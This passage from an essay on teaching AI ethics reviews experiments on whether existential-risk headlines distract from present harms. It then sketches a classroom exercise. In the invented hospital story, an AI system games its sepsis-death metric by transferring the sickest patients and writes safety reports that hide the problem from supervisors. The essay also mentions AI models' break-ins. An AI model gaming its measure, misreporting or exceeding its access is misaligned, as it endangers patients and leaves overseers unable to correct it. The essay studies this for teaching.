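Narayanan was commenting on an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi (2025). *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi ran three online studies with 10,800 participants between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 Americans, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in the United Kingdom, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans.

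In each study, one group read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks. Another group read about immediate harms, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the writing style would be the same across topics. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how great their impact would be.

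The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings. A dash means that the study didn't use that scale.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12, possibly chance |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | +0.36, possibly chance | +0.07, possibly chance |
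| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | – | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, possibly chance |

The headlines raised people's ratings of how capable AI is of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point, but they didn't consistently reduce concern about present harms. Across the studies, people also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and they corrected for the number of tests because some of that many will look significant by chance. After the correction, the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. Study 3, which was larger and had participants rate every statement in each category instead of one, found a slight rise. Its figures are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so if five headlines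 do distract people, the effect is probably small.

The LessWrong post overstates the opposite case when it concludes that the existential headlines clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Study 1 supports that conclusion, but the increases in Study 3 could easily be due to chance.

No other team seems to have repeated the experiment. The September 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* still describes the question as contested. It cites Hoes and Gilardi on one side and, on the other, Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make documented harms less visible. Both could be right, since voters may care about facial recognition as much as ever while a ministry assigns its only two AI specialists to other work.

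According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international AI conferences focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. This shift counts against the idea that catastrophe stories hold politicians' attention permanently, but it doesn't show that any of that attention went to people like Robert Williams instead.

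### From five headlines to a semester

Students on a course get far more exposure to a subject than people who read five headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a talk at Harvard, followed by a two-sided conversation. The audience's median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. People who go to such a talk are unusually interested in the subject, and those who knew least beforehand tended to change their estimates most. Still, if one event can move estimates this far, fourteen weeks of scenarios may affect students more than a few headlines affected readers. A teacher could find out by asking students about present and catastrophic harms at the start and end of the course.

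A more basic difficulty is that concern, unlike class time, isn't limited to a fixed total. A participant can rate both extinction and biased hiring software 10 out of 10, but the time a teacher spends on one in class can't be spent on the other.

Catastrophe stories may also take up more class time than planned because they are fun to discuss. One expert interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* praised the "wonderful stories" in books about superintelligence, but warned that a risk isn't the greatest one just because it is easy to talk about. In seminars, most students have an opinion about Skynet, but they say little about how police should check a facial recognition match unless they have done the reading.

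There is little evidence that catastrophe stories have drawn attention away from present harms in computing ethics courses. The Kentucky course and the Black Mirror Writers Room both spend much of their time on familiar subjects such as surveillance. The complaint is more plausible for clubs and courses devoted to AI safety. *Big bang, low bar* mentions a 2023 *Washington Post* article on how elite universities such as Stanford became "fixated on the AI apocalypse". However, an optional AI safety course takes time from whatever else the student might have chosen, which could be an unrelated subject such as computer graphics, and not from a compulsory ethics course.

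Lack of time can push both catastrophe stories and present harms out of a course. A reading list from Aalborg University in Denmark assigns only Parts I and IV of *AI as Normal Technology*, about 6,500 words of an essay of 15,000 to 18,000. This is a reasonable cut for a class on AI policy, but it omits the part that contains both the argument against the paperclip maximizer and the list of discrimination, job losses and other systemic harms. Students who read only the assigned parts miss both, so catastrophe stories are not the reason they miss the present harms.

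### Replies from people who warn of catastrophe

The most common reply is that the two concerns support each other. The LessWrong post argues that most measures against one kind of harm either help with the other or don't affect it, though it accepts that anyone with limited resources has to choose. A commenter there makes the reverse of the distraction complaint, fearing that people who focus on short-term problems will draw money and talent away from preventing extinction. Hoes and Gilardi's article focuses on whether existential stories reduce concern about immediate harms, so it doesn't settle whether the commenter's fear is justified.

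Experts' worries also span familiar harms and potential catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), followed by the centralisation of power (23.5), disinformation (22.1), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6 each). A course that followed this list would cover both kinds of risk. The study appeared in June 2026, before Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins, so it can't show whether experts have become more worried since.

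Those break-ins may be teachers' best reply, because they show that misalignment is already causing harm. A class can discuss what Anthropic owes the companies involved without inventing a scenario. But that doesn't justify spending the same hour on extinction.

### One story with both kinds of harm

A teacher can save time by choosing a story in which one fault causes first a familiar harm and then a much larger one. The example here is invented and fits a 75-minute class.

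A hospital installs an AI system to reduce deaths from sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Managers judge it by the number of deaths that doctors record as sepsis. The system starts recommending that the sickest patients go to other hospitals before anyone has diagnosed them, and recorded deaths fall. Lena, a night nurse, notices that the system's warnings come late for people who rarely see a doctor, because their records contain little information. Her managers are pleased with the figures and let the system assign beds and write the safety reports. Three hundred other hospitals adopt it. When Lena's complaint reaches someone who could switch the system off, that person checks the safety reports and finds nothing wrong.

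1. **The patients (25 minutes).** Students read only as far as Lena's discovery. They work out who was harmed, who could have complained and what test would have revealed the problem. The teacher then describes a real case from Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. A sepsis prediction tool made by the company Epic looked accurate in internal tests, but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the facts it used was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on doctors who had spotted the sepsis themselves.
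2. **The loss of control (25 minutes).** Students read the rest and identify which safeguard fails at each step. They then compare the system with the robot that steals paperclips. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect the hospital to withdraw a system that behaved this badly early on. In the story it doesn't, because the bad behaviour improves the only figure the managers check. Students can argue about whether a real hospital would be so careless.
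3. **The remedies (25 minutes).** Each group proposes two rules and says which harm each would prevent.

Some rules help with both present harms and the dangers in catastrophe stories. For example, the hospital could count deaths among the patients it transfers and keep the results where the system can't alter them. That would expose the harm to patients and make it harder for the system to mislead its supervisors.

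Other rules help with one concern but make the other worse. Suppose the government licenses only two companies to make hospital AI. Inspectors can watch two companies closely, which makes a runaway system easier to catch. But a single flaw could affect half the country's hospitals, and the companies would face little pressure to keep prices down. Allowing more companies in would spread power among them but make dangerous systems harder to track. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this conflict in AI policy generally and doubt that a simple compromise can resolve it.

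The story also leaves out harms that people cause on purpose. Bender and Hanna describe apps that teenagers use to make fake nude pictures of their classmates. The app does what its user wants, so a lesson about misaligned hospital software won't help a class discuss it. That subject needs its own hour, as does the arrest of Robert Williams after police trusted a match without checking it properly.

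A 50-minute class is too short for both discussions in full. In a compulsory course for future programmers, the teacher should usually cut the discussion of loss of control, because far more of the students will work on ordinary software for hospitals, banks and employers than on the most advanced AI. In an AI safety course, the teacher should probably shorten both discussions rather than cut the one about patients, because the rest of the course is unlikely to return to someone like the patient whose warning came too late.
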